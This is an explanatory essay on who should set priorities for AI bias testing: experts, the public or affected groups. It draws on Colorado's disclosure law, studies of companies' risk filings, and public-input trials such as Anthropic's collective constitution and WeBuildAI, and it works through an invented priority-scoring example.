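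Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new disclosure duties, although people can still sue for discrimination under older laws. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of a full-time employee.

### What companies test and disclose

Companies often use the law's list of protected groups to decide which groups to check for bias. *From Values to Frameworks* reports interviews in which 11 practitioners who develop, market or sell AI agents responded to dilemmas, including one about a tool that schedules factory shifts. Most of them seldom appealed to values such as fairness. Many reasoned from law, company policy or business practice, and one software engineer argued that responsibility lies entirely with the people who use a tool. An applied scientist went further than most laws do and considered a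 tool unfair if its results were correlated with gender, age or parental status. Eleven interviews can't show how common each attitude is, but they suggest that adding an attribute to the law would affect what some engineers look for.

Companies publicly disclose little about which groups they test. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described to US investors. They sorted both into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, false information and security flaws. In 950 cases (50%), the company had not mentioned that type of risk before the incident and did not mention it in its next filing.

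| Who or what the incident harmed | Share that companies never disclosed |
|---|---|
| Individuals or organisations | 41% |
| Groups of people | 53% |
| Society | 78% |

Companies have become much more willing to mention bias. Before 2024, they failed to disclose the relevant risk in 85% of incidents of representational harm, such as stereotyping. Since then, the share has been 3%. The researchers couldn't determine whether ChatGPT's success, new regulation or something else caused the change. Of 82 discrimination incidents at companies that had not previously mentioned the risk, only one led to a disclosure.

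The improvement is also smaller than it looks, because a filing counts as disclosing a risk even if it mentions only the general type. Almost half of the valid matches between incidents and disclosures rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. A warning that AI may produce biased results would count even if the company had not compared any groups. The study also leaves out companies that did not file with the US securities regulator. One of them, OpenAI, had more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's owner.

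US securities law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that filings therefore tend to mention harm to other people only when it could cost the company money, for instance through a lawsuit. If they are right, companies are less likely to disclose harms that the law doesn't cover. A bank whose software rejects too many Black applicants risks a discrimination claim, but a chatbot company whose product fails people who read poorly faces much less legal risk, so it has less reason to look for the problem or mention it.

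Many people distrust the companies and the government that now decide which groups to protect first. In the US survey by McClain and colleagues, 59% of the public and 55% of the AI experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% of the public and 53% of the experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. These answers are a reason to look for other ways of deciding, but they don't show whom people would trust instead.

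### Leaving the choice to specialists

Stephen Breyer, then a US appeals court judge, argued for expert control in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He wrote that public alarm leads governments to spend heavily on small risks and neglect larger ones, and proposed that a small group of experienced civil servants set priorities for health and safety regulation.

The argument has some force for AI bias, because specialists can compare thousands of results and find disparities that no single patient could see. They can also draw attention to groups too small to win a vote, such as people with albinism, whom one expert in the African study mentioned.

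But people can know where a system fails without knowing which failure to correct first. Suppose a hospital can either halve a small error that affects all its rural patients or eliminate a dangerous one that affects a few deaf patients. Its engineers can estimate the number of errors under each plan, but they aren't trained to compare a small benefit for many people with a large benefit for a few.

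Experts may also mistake their own priorities for everyone's. Jakesch and colleagues cite research on the false consensus effect, in which people assume that the wider population shares their group's opinions. The effect is hard to correct in a group whose members have similar backgrounds, because nobody is likely to question the assumption. Recruiting more widely would help, but differences in sex and race explained only a small part of the gap between practitioners and the public in that survey.

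Expert control also doesn't settle whether the people affected have consented. Patients may accept an AI tool because specialists approved it, without knowing that the specialists tested it only on people who read well. A company can also consult its specialists as superficially as it consults the public. For example, a fairness team that can recommend a test but can't delay a product has little control over priorities.

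### Leaving the choice to the public

The case for public control starts with the premise that priorities are value judgments. Jakesch and colleagues acknowledge that lay people may lack the technical knowledge to evaluate AI systems, but argue that on ethical questions they have legitimate knowledge that experts might not be aware of. Asiedu and colleagues likewise want policy makers to include the public's views in decisions about AI.

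Neither team proposes that majority opinion alone should decide. Jakesch and colleagues warn that opinion research cannot replace ethical reasoning, because a survey can show what people prefer but not whether they are right to prefer it. Their respondents' preference for privacy over fairness doesn't settle whether a bank should collect data on race to check its software. The researchers suggest that practitioners would have to justify any choice that goes against a widely held preference, but the public could not overrule a well-justified choice.

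Public control is most vulnerable where people lack information. If people wrongly believe that an AI tool works as well for them as for others, their consent to it means little. Education could help, and Asiedu and colleagues recommend teaching the public about both the opportunities of AI and fairness, alongside local participation in research. Teaching both matters because if a campaign taught people only what experts fear, it would be hard to tell whether later surveys measured the public's own priorities or the campaign's effect.

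Majorities can overlook minorities without ill will. If 30% of a country's people read poorly and 1% are deaf, and everyone votes to protect their own group first, deaf people will lose every vote. Prejudice makes this worse for stigmatized groups, such as sexual minorities. One possible solution is to guarantee every group a minimum standard of protection and let the public decide only which groups get more. Someone other than the majority would then have to set the minimum.

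Asking the public solves the problem of unrepresentative experts only if the sample is representative. A government that followed the answers to the African survey would mostly be following the views of graduates. Those who ask the public can also easily ignore the result. A company that surveys the public after designing a product can publish the answers it likes without changing the product.

### Giving affected people the decision

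Another view is that those who bear the harm should decide. Disability activists express this in the slogan "nothing about us without us". Jakesch and colleagues summarise a further argument from standpoint theorists, philosophers who study how social position affects what people know. The argument is that people from long-excluded groups may notice false assumptions that everyone else shares.

Many of the African experts took a similar view. A community health worker from Kenya told Asiedu and colleagues that communities could explain their environment, past illnesses and the cultural views that affect their health if developers involved them from the start. The user audits of a comment filter provide some evidence that this kind of knowledge helps.

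Giving seats on a panel to the people who have most to lose protects small groups better than voting does, and it seeks those people's consent. The main difficulty is finding them. A Hausa speaker who doesn't know that a chatbot serves her badly has no reason to ask for a seat. Someone has to measure the disparity before anyone can invite her, which gives specialists considerable influence over who takes part. Those who take part may also be unrepresentative. For example, a literacy charity could send a graduate to speak for people who cannot read.

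Guessing what affected people want is also risky. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, experience of discrimination did not make people more likely to put fairness before performance. This is a reason for companies to ask affected people rather than assume the answer. It also means that replacing a general panel with people who have faced discrimination might not change the priorities.

When several groups compete for the same budget, each can describe the harm it suffers, but none is well placed to compare that harm with what the other groups suffer. For example, a panel of deaf patients and a panel of Hausa speakers could each make a convincing case for being protected first. Whoever chairs the meeting or controls the budget would then choose between them.

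Token consultation is a particular danger here because the involvement of a few participants can make a product seem morally legitimate. Before the interviews, Asiedu and colleagues asked the African experts for examples of good and bad practices in collecting data. The bad practices they listed included "tokenistic involvement" of local researchers, coercion, and building models that the people who supplied the data cannot use. The good ones included fair payment, informed consent and making sure local people benefit.

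Even the researchers' recommendation could allow tokenism. They argue that local participation could bridge the gap between worried experts and an optimistic public, "thus fostering better adoption" of AI. Participants recruited to increase adoption may be able to improve a tool, but it is unclear whether they could reject it.

### Dividing the work

Slovic ended his 1987 article on risk by arguing that experts and the public each have something valid to contribute. Applied to AI bias, this suggests that experts should estimate how likely each disparity is, while the public or the affected groups decide how much it matters. Asiedu and colleagues recommend combining education with local participation, and Jakesch and colleagues propose that practitioners explain unpopular choices. Both proposals fit this division of roles.

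In an invented example, a health service wants to improve its chatbot but can address only one attribute this year. Experts estimate the probability of a serious disparity, the number of patients it would affect and the severity of the harm on a scale from 1 to 10. A public panel then gives each attribute a weight.

Priority score = likelihood × people affected × severity × public weight

| Attribute | Likelihood | People affected per 1,000 patients | Severity | Score before public weights |
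|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low literacy | 0.9 | 200 | 2 | 360 |
| Minority language | 0.8 | 50 | 6 | 240 |
| Speech disability | 0.6 | 20 | 10 | 120 |

Three panels with different values could put three different attributes first.

| Public weights (literacy, language, disability) | Scores | First priority |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 360, 240, 120 | Literacy |
| 1, 2, 2 | 360, 480, 240 | Language |
| 1, 1, 4 | 360, 240, 480 | Speech disability |

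With this method, the panel sees the experts' estimates before it decides, so its choice is better informed than an ordinary survey answer. Anyone who objects to the result can also see whether they disagree with an estimate or with a weight.

But the formula also contains value judgments. It multiplies by the number of people affected, which puts small groups at a disadvantage before the panel gives its views. If the health service considers only the risk to each person, the scores become 1.8 for literacy, 4.8 for language and 6.0 for disability, which reverses the order. The experts' data don't determine which calculation is fairer.

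Severity is a value judgment too, even though the experts supply it. If they rate the harm from low literacy as 1 instead of 2, its score falls to 180 and language ranks first. Doctors who had never met a patient who couldn't read might easily give the lower rating. Likelihood is closer to a matter of fact, but there is little evidence for it. The share of African experts who expected a disparity could serve as an estimate, but it could be far from the actual probability.

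Averaging the public's weights can also hide the views of a minority. If 90% of the panel give speech disability a weight of 1, and the 10% who know someone with such a disability give it a 5, the average is 1.4. That raises the score for speech disability from 120 to only 168 and leaves it in last place. The health service could publish the spread of the weights as well as the average, or give the people who know most about the harm a separate vote.

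An organiser can reduce public participation to a token by limiting the weights the panel may choose. If the weights must be between 0.9 and 1.1, literacy can't score less than 324 and language can't score more than 264, so the panel can't change which group comes first. As a simple safeguard, the health service can calculate in advance which weights would change the order. In this example, language comes first only if its weight is more than 1.5 times literacy's, and disability only if its weight is more than three times literacy's.

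The scores also leave out several things that would matter in practice.

- **Cost:** If helping people who read poorly costs ten times as much as helping people with speech disabilities, the second project prevents more expected harm for the same money, by the experts' own scores.
- **Overlap:** Someone who speaks a minority language and also reads poorly counts in two rows, but may face a worse problem than either row describes.
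- **Missing attributes:** Rural residence has no score at all because nobody put it on the list.

For these reasons, the formula is more useful for revealing disagreements than for settling them. The affected groups should help choose the list and the severity ratings, not just adjust the weights at the end.

### Trials of public input

Colorado's replacement law is an example of ordinary public consultation. According to the Colorado House Democrats, a task force convened by the governor spent six months on a framework to balance the interests of businesses and consumers, and the law included many of its recommendations. The law also required the attorney general to involve consumer advocates, AI developers, companies that use AI and sector regulators in writing the detailed rules. The list does not include the people whom biased decisions are most likely to harm, although consumer advocates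 may speak for some of them.

The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) invited all members of the public to comment between 11 August and 26 October 2026. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that groups from technology, banking and other industries used the opportunity to press the attorney general to reconsider the rules and the short time for complying with them.

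In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, that the October draft included a number of constructive changes in response to earlier comments. The starting date remained 1 January 2027, although the Chamber wanted at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. The attorney general offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

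The consultation gave the public no say over which groups to protect, because the legislature had replaced the list of attributes with a reference to existing law before it opened. People could comment on notices, human review and deadlines. Commenting also takes time and legal knowledge, which a trade association can pay for but a rejected job applicant usually can't.

Fewer trials ask the public directly about values, and the best-known ones are older. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 US adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. About half of the ideas in the resulting rules overlapped with Anthropic's existing rules. The public's rules put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

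Anthropic trained one small model on the public's rules and another on the company's own. The first showed less bias than the second in a standard test covering nine social attributes, and did about as well in language and mathematics. In 2024, the company added one of the public's principles, on disability rights, to the rules it used to train Claude 3. The public therefore got disability more attention, but the company decided which of the public's ideas to adopt. The organisers favoured statements that appealed to people on different sides of an argument. This protects against one camp dominating, but could exclude a measure that a small group needs and many others dislike.

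The *WeBuildAI* project, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019, gave participants more direct influence. A US charity that delivers surplus food had to decide which organisations should receive each donation. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers' time, while sending it to poorer areas may be fairer. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations each helped build a small computer model of their own priorities, and the models voted on where each donation should go.

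The researchers found that this made the distribution fairer and revealed inconsistencies in how staff had made decisions. The people who eat the food were represented only by the organisations that serve them. The project also had two advantages that a national health chatbot lacks: the charity knew who its participants were, and the participants understood the choice they were making.
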